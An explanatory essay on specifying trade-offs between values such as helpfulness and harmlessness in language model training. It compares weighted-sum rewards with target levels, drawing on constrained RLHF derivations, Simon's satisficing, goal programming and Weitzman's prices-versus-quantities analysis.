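# Target levels or maximization: specifying trade-offs when an AI model must serve several values

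## Values as scores, weights and target levels

Developers usually want an AI model to serve several values at once. A chatbot's replies, for example, should be helpful, harmless, true and concise. These values often conflict. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines will never give dangerous advice about them, but it also won't help a nurse who asks about one. Someone therefore has to decide how much of one value to give up for a given amount of another, and express that decision in a form that a training procedure can use.

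Developers commonly specify trade-offs between values in one of two ways. They can score the model on each value, weight the scores, and train the model to maximize the total. Or they can set a target level that counts as enough for each value and look for a model that reaches all of them. Most language model training uses weights. Target levels come from management science and the study of how people choose, and some researchers now apply them to language models too.

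### How a value becomes a number

Weights and levels both need numbers to work on. The usual source is a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number for the quality of the reply. Developers train it on people's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from a dataset of such choices. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit the reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula:

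$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the other reply, and $r$ is the score. A reply that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher in about 88%. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. As Liu and colleagues point out, one could add the same constant to every score and the fit would be exactly as good. This is harmless for anyone who adds up weighted scores, because the constant raises every total equally. It is a nuisance for anyone who wants to say that 65 is enough, since 65 on one reward model's scale may be 165 on another's. (Changing the unit, by contrast, upsets the weights: doubling all the scores for one value has the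 same effect as doubling its weight.)

A reward model can score replies on overall quality or on one value alone. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two values sometimes trade off and a single model would have had trouble doing well on both. Other developers replace the reward model with a simple rule or with a judge, which is a general-purpose language model that grades replies. A value score is a number that measures how well a reply serves one value, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge or a rule.

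Value scores can be very crude. One experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores a reply's helpfulness as its word count divided by 120, capped at 1, so 120 words of nonsense get full marks. Harmlessness is one minus the probability of harm reported by a toxicity classifier. This score was 0.999 before training began, because the classifier responds to toxic language but not to polite help with a dangerous request. The paper uses these rules to keep the scoring errors of judges and learned reward models out of its results. Still, a high harmlessness score does not mean that a model is harmless, whether the scores are weighted or given target levels.

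### How training uses the scores

A policy is a way a model can behave, defined formally by the probability that the model writes each possible reply to each prompt. Changing the model's parameters changes the policy. A policy's score on each value is the average of its replies' scores on that value over many prompts.

The standard recipe for changing a policy by means of scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start from a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text, and train it further on good replies by people, which gives it the habit of following instructions. They then build the reward model from comparisons. In the last stage the language model writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Liu and colleagues write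 the aim of this last stage as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the replies $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the probabilities the two models assign to replies differ, and is zero when they are the same. $\tau$ sets the penalty's weight.

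Developers use the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. Training on the score alone tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimization, in which the measured score keeps rising while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. In bad cases, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model ends up producing nonsensical text. The textbook reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the penalty. The exceptions are mainly in training for long chains of reasoning, where rules can often check the answer and developers may want the model to move far from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two such cases and adds a more basic reservation, that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward by keeping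 the policy close to the starting model but does not correct the reward itself.

So far there is one score. With several values, each with a score of its own, the recipe needs a way to get back to one number, and the usual way is a weighted sum. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, define it for any number of values:

$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 R_1(\pi) + w_2 R_2(\pi) + \dots + w_d R_d(\pi) - f(\pi)$$

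$R_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average score on value $i$, the weights $w_i$ are zero or more and add up to one, and $f(\pi)$ is the penalty for leaving the reference model, if the developers use one. Combining rewards in this way is called linear scalarization, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes it as a standard approach. Two well-known Chinese models, Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, are examples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that Kimi k1.5's developers added a reward for the length of replies to the original reward, with an explicit weight. For DeepSeek V3.2, *GDPO* (2026) lists rewards for correct outcomes and for keeping to one language, along with a penalty on length.

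### Where target levels come from

A target level is the score on one value that somebody has specified as enough. The idea goes back to the American economist Herbert Simon. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), traces it to a study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending achieved. Simon later proposed that people in such conditions form an aspiration, a notion of how good an option they ought to find, and take the first option that meets it. He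 called this satisficing, a Northumbrian word that merges "satisfying" and "sufficing". The aspiration rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, considers options with several values, such as two jobs that a person compares by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, which have no common unit. Simon proposes setting a level $k_i$ for each component and counting an option as satisfactory when $V_i \geq k_i$ for every $i$. A high salary therefore does not make up for prestige below its level. His main reason for the rule was that people generally don't have weights for comparing the components. This is a claim about what people know, and it doesn't settle whether they would do better with weights if they had them, which is the point in dispute over satisficing.

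Goal programming, which made target levels into something a computer can solve for, began with a problem about pay. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955), in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, were looking for a salary formula for executives, in this case at a division of General Electric. The formula had to fit the company's hierarchy and other policies that management prescribed, as two of the three recalled in *Goal programming and constrained regression* (1975), and ordinary regression could not cope with such conditions. So they kept the conditions fixed and minimized the sum of the absolute deviations. They also split each deviation into two variables, one for falling below and one for going above, which turned the task into a linear program, a type of problem with reliable methods of solution. In the general form that González-Pachón and Romero (2010),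 in *Goal Programming*, give, each goal becomes an equation:

$$f_i(x) + n_i - p_i = t_i$$

Option $x$ scores $f_i(x)$ on value $i$, which has target $t_i$. The score falls below the target by $n_i$ or exceeds it by $p_i$. If more of the value is better, only the shortfall $n_i$ is unwanted. The method picks the option that minimizes the sum of the unwanted deviations, or some other combination of them, depending on the variant.

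The link between the pay formula and Simon is looser than later accounts can make it seem. The name "goal programming" first appeared in 1961, in an appendix to a textbook by Charnes and Cooper. González-Pachón and Romero remark that even there the two were analysing linear programs with contradictory conditions, not decisions with several goals. They base modern goal programming, rather than this early work, on satisficing. Simon's rule also only sorts options into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, while goal programming ranks the unsatisfactory ones as well. *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) describes goals as conditions to be met "as closely as possible" and allows a weight on each deviation. Somebody who adopts target levels to avoid weights may therefore need weights after all if the targets turn out to be too high.

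*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) combines satisficing with maximization in language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one value and only requires the others to clear a threshold. It works while the model is writing, without any retraining. In a test of the idea, a small open model wrote 20 replies to each prompt from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the replies for harmlessness, with scores running from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which replies were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored −12 or more to be harmless. This supports the view that meeting a threshold can achieve much of what maximization would. However, the share of harmless replies kept rising with the score, and a failure rate of several in a hundred would be too high for many uses.

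### Six policies

A small example with invented numbers shows how weights and targets differ. Suppose a developer is choosing among six policies, each a trained version of the same chatbot, and has scored each from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Because training is finished, the penalty for moving away from the reference model does not apply. The table lists the scores, the weighted sum with equal weights of 0.5, and the shortfall from targets of 65 for helpfulness and 68 for harmlessness.

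| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, equal weights | Shortfall from targets (65, 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 28 on harmlessness |
| B | 80 | 62 | 71 | 6 on harmlessness |
| C | 66 | 70 | 68 | none |
| D | 60 | 84 | 72 | 5 on helpfulness |
| E | 40 | 92 | 66 | 25 on helpfulness |
| F | 55 | 60 | 57.5 | 10 on helpfulness, 8 on harmlessness |

We can rule out policy F because B, C and D are each more helpful and more harmless. F is dominated, meaning that some other policy is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these two values has no reason to pick a dominated policy. The other five policies form the Pareto front, the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. From A to E, helpfulness falls and harmlessness rises at every step, so we cannot choose among them from the scores alone.

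With equal weights, D scores highest at 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 84 = 72, one point ahead of B. With the targets (65, 68), the choice is C, the only policy that reaches both. C ranks third by the equally weighted sum, and no other pair of weights would rank it first.

The two answers differ because a weighted sum lets D's 84 for harmlessness compensate for its 60 for helpfulness. Under the targets, an 84 for harmlessness counts no more than a 68 would, and D is ruled out because its helpfulness is 5 points too low. Whether D should be ruled out depends on what the scores stand for. If users give up on a chatbot that scores below 65 for helpfulness, D's extra harmlessness doesn't benefit them. If 65 was an arbitrary round number, the developer has given up 14 points of harmlessness for 6 points of helpfulness without a good reason.

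The consequences of weights are also hard to foresee. Kim and colleagues imagine a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and gets a policy that doesn't behave as the user intended. In the table, those weights select A, which has a total of 77.5 but the lowest harmlessness score of all six, at 40. The user might be content with that, but probably didn't mean "three times as important" to allow a harmlessness score that low.

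Weights at least always select a policy, except when there is a tie, but targets may not. If the developer asks for 70 on both values, no policy qualifies. If the developer asks for 60 on both, B, C and D all qualify, and the targets don't determine which to choose. The developer can also treat the two values differently, for example by requiring at least 60 for harmlessness and then choosing the most helpful remaining policy, as SITAlign would. This selects B. Equal weights, a pair of targets, and a minimum for one value with the other maximized thus lead to three different chatbots from the same table.

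## When weights and targets choose the same policy, and when they do not

In training, weights and targets can often specify the same policy, even though equal weights picked policy D from the table and the targets picked C. If the developer uses the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model and treats each target as a floor on an average score, then for any floors the model can reach with a little to spare, some set of weights leads to exactly the same behaviour. Weights and targets can lead to different policies when one of the assumptions behind this result fails.

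### From floors to weights

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, set out the problem for language models. In its simplest form, the developer maximizes one value, say helpfulness, and sets a floor $t_i$ for each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r_1] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] \geq t_i \;\text{ for every other value } i$$

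The standard method gives each floor a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i \geq 0$ and moves the floors into the objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_1 + \sum_i \lambda_i (r_i - t_i)\Big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A policy that misses a floor now loses points, and $\lambda_i$ sets how many it loses per unit of shortfall. For given multipliers the terms $\lambda_i t_i$ are constants, so they have no influence on which policy comes out best. What remains is the average of $S = r_1 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, minus the penalty. This is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the first value and $\lambda_i$ on each of the others. (To make the weights add up to one, divide everything, including $\tau$, by their total.)

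The best policy for this weighted sum has an explicit formula:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. To see that no policy does better, write out the definition of the divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi_\lambda$, and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tau\, \mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

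The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the objective's strict concavity, which allows only one maximum.

The multiplier for a floor is zero if the policy meets that floor without it. Otherwise, the multiplier has to be just large enough to raise the average score to the floor. Such multipliers exist if some policy scores strictly above every floor. Li and colleagues assume this, as does *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) applies the result by first computing the multipliers and then training the model on the weighted sum they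 define, with no separate floor constraints.

The converse also holds. If a policy is trained to maximize a weighted sum with any positive weights, and the levels it reaches on the other values are then set as floors, the same policy solves the problem with floors. Any policy that met those floors and did better on the first value, net of the penalty, would also have had a higher weighted sum.

Suppose that $\tau = 1$ and the reference model chooses equally often between a direct reply, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a cautious reply, which scores 0 and 1. If the developer rewards only helpfulness, the trained model gives the direct reply 73% of the time, so harmlessness averages 0.27. If the developer adds a floor of 0.6 on average harmlessness, the cautious reply must become 1.5 times as likely as the direct one. This requires $e^{\lambda - 1} = 1.5$, so the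 multiplier $\lambda$ is about 1.41. Training with fixed weights of 1 on helpfulness and 1.41 on harmlessness would produce the same policy.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* interprets the multiplier as the sensitivity of the objective to a change in the threshold. In the two-reply case, raising the floor from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the objective by about 0.014, which is 0.01 times the multiplier. The correspondence between weights and targets also holds for the penalty on leaving the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a policy trained with this penalty is also the best policy under a fixed limit on how far it may move from that model.

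All this assumes a policy that can give any reply any probability. A real language model's probabilities depend on the parameters of a neural network, and Li and colleagues point out that the objective is no longer concave in those parameters. Training on two formulations with the same ideal solution can therefore produce different policies.

### Policies that no weights select

The table of six policies breaks the assumption more simply, because it has only six entries. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. D's total is $84 - 24w$ and B's is $62 + 18w$, so they tie at $w = 22/42$, or about 0.52. As $w$ increases, the policy with the highest total changes from E to D at about 0.29, from D to B at 0.52, and from B to A at about 0.69. C's total is $70 - 4w$, which comes closest to the highest total where D and B tie, but is still 3.5 points behind. So no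 weights select C, although no other policy in the table dominates it.

C is an unsupported policy. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) defines a single reply as supported if it is the best one for some range of weights. Every supported reply is on the Pareto front, but the front can also contain unsupported ones. On a chart with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last available policy. C lies 7.4 points of harmlessness below the line that joins D and B, so it is never the last policy touched. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument for any number of values, with a flat surface in place of the line.

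The derivation avoided this problem because it allowed mixtures. If B handles a randomly chosen half of all conversations and D handles the other half, the average scores are 70 for helpfulness and 73 for harmlessness, which beat C's 66 and 70. Mixing makes every point on the straight line between D and B available, which fills in the hollow and leaves no reason to choose C on its averages. The failure of weights to select C therefore matters only if the developer has to pick one policy from a list or has some reason to reject the mixture.

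The share of a front that weights can miss depends on the front's shape. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine collects one treasure and the more valuable treasures are farther away. The front has ten points and is hollow throughout, which is about as unfavourable to weights as a front can be. Eleven weight settings found two of the points, the nearest treasure and a very distant one. A rule that minimizes the largest weighted gap from an ideal point found three, and a method that keeps a set of undominated options as it learns found nine. In a second environment, with three values and a front of unknown shape, the weighted sum found more solutions than the largest-gap rule.

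For language models the evidence is thinner. Lu and colleagues argue that training a neural network produces hollow fronts which fixed weights cannot cover. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In one setting, their method averaged 85.0% accuracy and 619 tokens per answer, compared with 83.2% and 701 tokens for fixed weights. But this version of the method multiplies all the rewards by a common factor whenever training finds a new undominated result, so the ratio between the weights never changes. The gain therefore can't come from reaching policies that a fixed ratio misses, and more likely comes from better learning during training. A second version does shift the weights between the rewards, and it also did better than fixed weights, but better learning could explain that result too.

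### Averages and single replies

At the weight where D and B tie, every mixture of the two has the same total, 71.4. Maximizing the total therefore gives no reason to choose an equal mixture over B alone, even though the mixture meets the harmlessness target and B does not.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which weights and targets lead to different policies. A robot patrols three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. The robot can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin between the two permitted moves at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place. If weights replace the floors, with a reward of 1 at the base, the robot's behaviour depends on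 the rewards in the two regions. If both are less than 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one is more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the weights give no reason to choose one over another. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) had already proved that the right multipliers give the right value for the objective in such problems, but the patrol example shows that they need not identify the right policy. The example has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is what breaks such ties in language model training.

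Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adjusting the multipliers while the robot works. A region's multiplier grows as the robot falls behind on its quota there, until the robot switches to that region. None of the policies it switches between meets the quotas on its own, but the robot's patrol time meets them in the long run. The theory of targets for long-run averages goes back to a 1956 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, restated in Paxton's *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Blackwell's setting, a player faces an opponent and receives several scores in every round. The player can steer the average scores into a convex target set (one without hollows) if, for every set of weights, some randomized move keeps the expected weighted sum within the limit that the target set implies, whatever the opponent does. Meeting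 targets on long-run averages is therefore closely related to satisfying weighted sums.

Unlike a patrol that can make up for lost time, a chatbot that gives one person a dangerous reply can't make up for it by being careful with the next person. Yet nine replies that score 75 for harmlessness and one that scores 5 average 68, which meets the target in the running example. Or suppose that in the equal mixture of B and D, each policy's replies all score close to its average. Half of the users then get about 62 for harmlessness and the other half get about 60 for helpfulness, both below target. Nobody gets a reply that meets both targets, while with C everybody does. C is therefore better than the mixture if the targets apply to each reply, but worse if they apply to averages.

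*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, describes the same distinction in general terms. One can apply the user's utility function to each episode's scores and then average the results, or average the scores across episodes and then apply the function to those averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can for a target. If success means meeting both targets, the mixture always succeeds when the scores are averaged first and never succeeds when each episode is judged separately.

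A developer who wants a per-reply target can often turn it back into a requirement on an average by changing the score. The developer can score each reply 1 if it reaches 68 for harmlessness and 0 if it doesn't, then require an average of at least 0.99. The derivation applies to this requirement because it is a floor on an average score, so some weight on the new score will enforce it. But that weight applies to whether a reply passes, not to the reward model's harmlessness score, and in general no weight on the original score will enforce the same requirement.

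### When nobody knows what a target costs

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how much of one value must be given up to gain a point of the other, but developers usually don't know this before training. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a regulator in a similar position in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). The regulator can either offer a producer a price per unit or order a fixed quantity. Weights resemble prices, because each point on a value adds a set amount to the total, and target levels resemble quantities. This is only an analogy, since Weitzman was writing about pollution and industrial planning.

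If the regulator knows everything, it makes no difference whether it orders an output or announces a price. The best output is the one at which the last unit costs as much as it is worth, and either method can achieve it. Weitzman notes an exception when costs and benefits don't have the usual convex shapes, because there may then be no price that leads to a particular output. This is C's problem in another setting.

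Now suppose that the regulator is unsure of the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, but the producer will discover it. With a price, output falls when costs turn out high and rises when they turn out low. With an order, output stays the same whatever it costs. Weitzman approximates costs and benefits by quadratic curves near the best output and finds that the expected advantage of a price over an order is

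$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2\,C''^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the marginal cost, $C''$ is how fast the marginal cost rises with output, and $B''$ is how fast the marginal benefit changes with output, which is normally negative. The price is better if $C''$ is larger than the absolute value of $B''$, and the order is better if it is smaller.

For example, suppose a factory is meant to clean 100 tonnes of waste, and the regulator expects the last tonne to cost \$10 and to be worth \$10. The actual cost is equally likely to be \$12 or \$8, so $\sigma^2$ is 4. Each further tonne raises the marginal cost by \$1 and lowers the marginal benefit by \$3. At a price of \$10, a factory with high costs cleans only 98 tonnes. It saves \$22, but the public loses \$26, so setting a price is \$4 worse than ordering 100 tonnes. A factory with low costs cleans 102 tonnes, which costs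 \$18 more and adds only \$14 in benefits, so the price is again \$4 worse. The formula also gives $4 \times (-3 + 1)/2 = -4$. If each further tonne lowered the marginal benefit by only \$0.50, the price would be \$1 better than the order.

Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it makes prices and orders worse by the same amount. The choice depends instead on how sharply the value of each extra unit of benefit changes. One of Weitzman's examples of a sharp change is the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming. A helpfulness score below which users give up on a chatbot would be another, and in that case the analogy favours a target. If every point of harmlessness is worth about the same as the last, the analogy favours a weight.

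The formula also shows that a price can do enormous damage when marginal cost hardly rises with output. $C''$ is then close to zero, and a tiny error in the price causes a huge swing in output. Weights have the same problem with mixtures of D and B, where each point of helpfulness gained always lowers harmlessness by 1.1 points. A weight slightly below 22/42 leads to D alone and one slightly above it to B alone, a difference of 20 points of helpfulness and 22 of harmlessness. A developer who wants a particular mixture cannot select it by choosing a weight. The penalty for leaving the reference model makes such jumps less abrupt, and they matter less if the developer can easily measure the result and try again. Weitzman says that his comparison is irrelevant to planners who can adjust their instructions all the time, so it matters most for a model that will stay in use for months as first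 trained.

### When the model or its users change

Developers often reuse their settings on the next model, where the trade-offs may be different. In the earlier case with two replies, if a new reference model gives the cautious reply only 20% of the time, keeping the old weight of 1.41 on harmlessness lowers average harmlessness from 0.6 to 0.27. Keeping the floor of 0.6 instead requires raising the multiplier from 1.41 to 2.79. A change in what users ask also shifts the levels under fixed weights, or the implied weights under fixed targets, but only once the developer retrains the model, because a finished model does not adjust itself to restore a floor.

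Which is better depends on what the developer is surer of. A floor protects against a drop that nobody would have noticed until it was measured. But it also commits the developer to meeting it however much of the other values must be given up, and here the amount given up for each further gain in harmlessness has nearly doubled. A lower floor might have been better at that rate, so developers who use targets have reason to check the multipliers, which measure this trade-off.

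In *Reward is enough*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence and its abilities. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as accepting that there can be several objectives, but arguing that one number can represent a weighted combination of them and that a solution to the general problem will also cover special cases. Vamplew and colleagues raise three objections to using a single reward for several values. First, no choice of weights can produce some policies. Second, a more complicated formula, such as one with a threshold, could fix this but would make learning harder. An agent can rise above a threshold and later fall back below it, so its reward has to wait until the end of the task, and until then the agent must keep track of its score on each objective. Third, an agent that has only seen the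 combined number must learn again when people's preferences change, whereas an agent that learned from separate scores can recombine them.

The second objection has little force for a chatbot. A reward model typically scores a reply only once it is complete, so a threshold on that score delays nothing. The objection has more force for agents that work for hours and collect rewards along the way. The third objection seems to me to hold in both cases, but acting on it requires extra computation, as Vamplew and colleagues admit, and it is more about what is convenient to learn from than about what a number can express. Results from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues support this distinction. They trained language models to give three answers at a time and rewarded each set for its best answer under randomly drawn weights. When a search procedure could pick the best of many candidates, these models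 matched or beat models trained directly on one fixed weighted sum, even when judged by that same sum. A single number can therefore be adequate for judging results without being the best thing to train on. However, the method does not help with policies like C, because its reward never requires an unsupported answer.

### Curved utilities

Weitzman conceded that there is no reason in principle to limit a regulator to one price or one quantity. The regulator could announce a whole schedule of payments, and Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, later looked for the best schedule when costs and benefits are uncertain. For a model, the counterpart is a utility with diminishing returns, in which each further point on a value counts for less than the one before. One such function is

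$$U(\pi) = -\sum_i e^{-(R_i(\pi) - t_i)/s}$$

Here $R_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average score on value $i$, $t_i$ is a reference level, and $s$ sets how gradually the returns diminish. A score well below its level lowers the total a great deal, while a score well above it adds almost nothing. With levels of 65 and 68 and $s = 5$, the totals are −1.49 for C, −2.76 for D and −3.37 for B, so C wins although no weighted sum selects it. With $s = 20$ they are −1.86, −1.73 and −1.82, and D wins, as it did with equal weights. A larger $s$ makes the function behave more like a weighted sum, while a smaller $s$ makes the choice depend more on the value with the lowest margin over its level. This is why functions of this type are known as soft versions of "maximin", the rule of making the worst score as high as possible. The developer still has to choose the levels and $s$.

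In small simulated worlds, the curvature of an agent's utility function affects how it learns. In one world, an agent carries bottles to a destination and may drop some on the way. An agent with a hard threshold on damage sometimes stopped making progress early in training, because every action that could finish the task also risked exceeding the threshold. An agent whose utility grew logarithmically with gains and fell exponentially with losses kept improving at both the task and avoiding damage, and made fewer mistakes while it learned. By the end of training the two agents did equally well, and in a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the threshold worked better. In another world, an agent needs both food and drink. Adding the two scores with equal weights led it to collect only one, while curved utilities led it to alternate between them.

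The exact shape of the utility curve also matters. When the experimenters added very valuable gold alongside the food and drink, an agent with logarithmic utility spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it. An agent whose utility levelled off completely spent 40, because once it had some gold, more was worth almost nothing. A function that levels off is like a target in that it can lead the agent to pass up a large gain that is easy to get.

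*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies an exponential curve across people instead of values. The method takes several candidate replies from a model and favours those that no group of raters strongly dislikes. In the paper's tests, it reduced disagreement while average quality stayed competitive. The developer can either cap the loss that disagreement causes or subtract a weighted penalty for it. Because the list of candidates is finite, a reply that would be chosen under the cap can be missed when using the penalty, just as C is missed when using weights.

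## Whether stopping at good enough is rational and safe

A developer with those targets can stop looking once policy C has reached 65 for helpfulness and 68 for harmlessness. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether it is rational to settle for a good enough option when a better one may be available. AI researchers also care about this question because many of the accidents they fear come from optimizing a score too far, and an agent that stops at "enough" might avoid them.

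### Simon's reasons for stopping early

According to Simon, the ideal chooser of economic theory must attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and know which outcomes each action can lead to, usually with their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do these computations in complicated situations, so he looked for rules that require less knowledge and computation.

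Chess players have such a rule. In a typical middle game, eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ legal sequences. Simon tested a simpler search on two positions, in which the player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if that one fails. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. A player who searches this way only has to recognize a win, not measure how good every position is.

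Simon's other main example is a person selling a house, who regards \$15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Offers of \$16,000 and \$25,000 are then both satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer \$25,000. Simon answers this objection by pointing out that offers usually arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, equally likely to be \$14,000, \$17,000 or \$20,000. On the last day the seller takes anything, which brings in \$17,000 on average, so \$17,000 is the acceptance price on the second day. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect \$18,000, which becomes the acceptance price on the first.

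The target level in this example is the same one a maximizer would use, but working it out requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in, and adjusts the price without calculating any probabilities.

Simon also suggests that "satisfactory or not" can be a good approximation when the benefit of a higher price levels off quickly. Neither answer applies to a seller who has offers of \$16,000 and \$25,000 on the same day and would benefit from the extra money. In Simon's formal model, that seller takes the higher offer.

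### When the better option is already in view

Philosophers disagree about that last kind of case. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, calls a situation transparent if the chooser knows exactly what the options are and how they rank. He reports a consensus that satisficing can be appropriate as a rule for when to stop searching, but satisficing in a transparent situation is far more controversial.

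The argument against stopping at good enough concerns a chooser who knows that one option is better than another by their own standards. If taking the better option requires no further sacrifice and conflicts with nothing else they care about, they have a reason to take it and no reason to refuse. Rational people act on the balance of their reasons, so they would take it. In Pettit and Slote's exchange, *Satisficing consequentialism* (1984), Pettit accepted that satisficing without a special reason is irrational, but thought that good reasons for it sometimes exist.

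Slote disagreed. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) recalls one of his examples, in which you are no longer hungry after a good lunch but would still enjoy a free chocolate bar nearby. Slote thinks you can reasonably do without it. A critic can reply that you either don't value the extra pleasure, in which case the bar isn't better, or have some unstated reason to refuse, such as a dislike of greed. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* finds satisficing very attractive for subjective values such as happiness, and its comparison with another rule suggests that the kind of value matters. Nietzsche's wish to maximize the excellence of the most excellent people is understandable, but nobody wants society to maximize the happiness of its happiest members. If so, satisficing could make sense for some of a model's values and not for others.

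Tucker thinks most defences of satisficing actually defend what he calls motivated submaximization. A person wants as much of some good as possible but takes less because of a competing consideration, such as loyalty to family, or because there is no best option. If a genie offers you any level of welfare you name, you could always have named a higher one, but naming a very high level is still better than turning the genie down. Henry Richardson, who contributed to Michael Byron's 2004 collection on satisficing and maximizing, calls the rationality of such choices "banal". For Tucker, a true satisficer aims at the good enough purely for its own sake, a position he finds rarely held and poorly defended.

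Developers who set a target, such as a harmlessness score of 68, usually do so for a further reason, and some of these reasons no longer apply once a better option has been found. For example, a developer might stop at the target to avoid the cost of searching for a better policy. Once the developer has trained and tested a better policy, that money is already spent, and rejecting the policy won't recover it.

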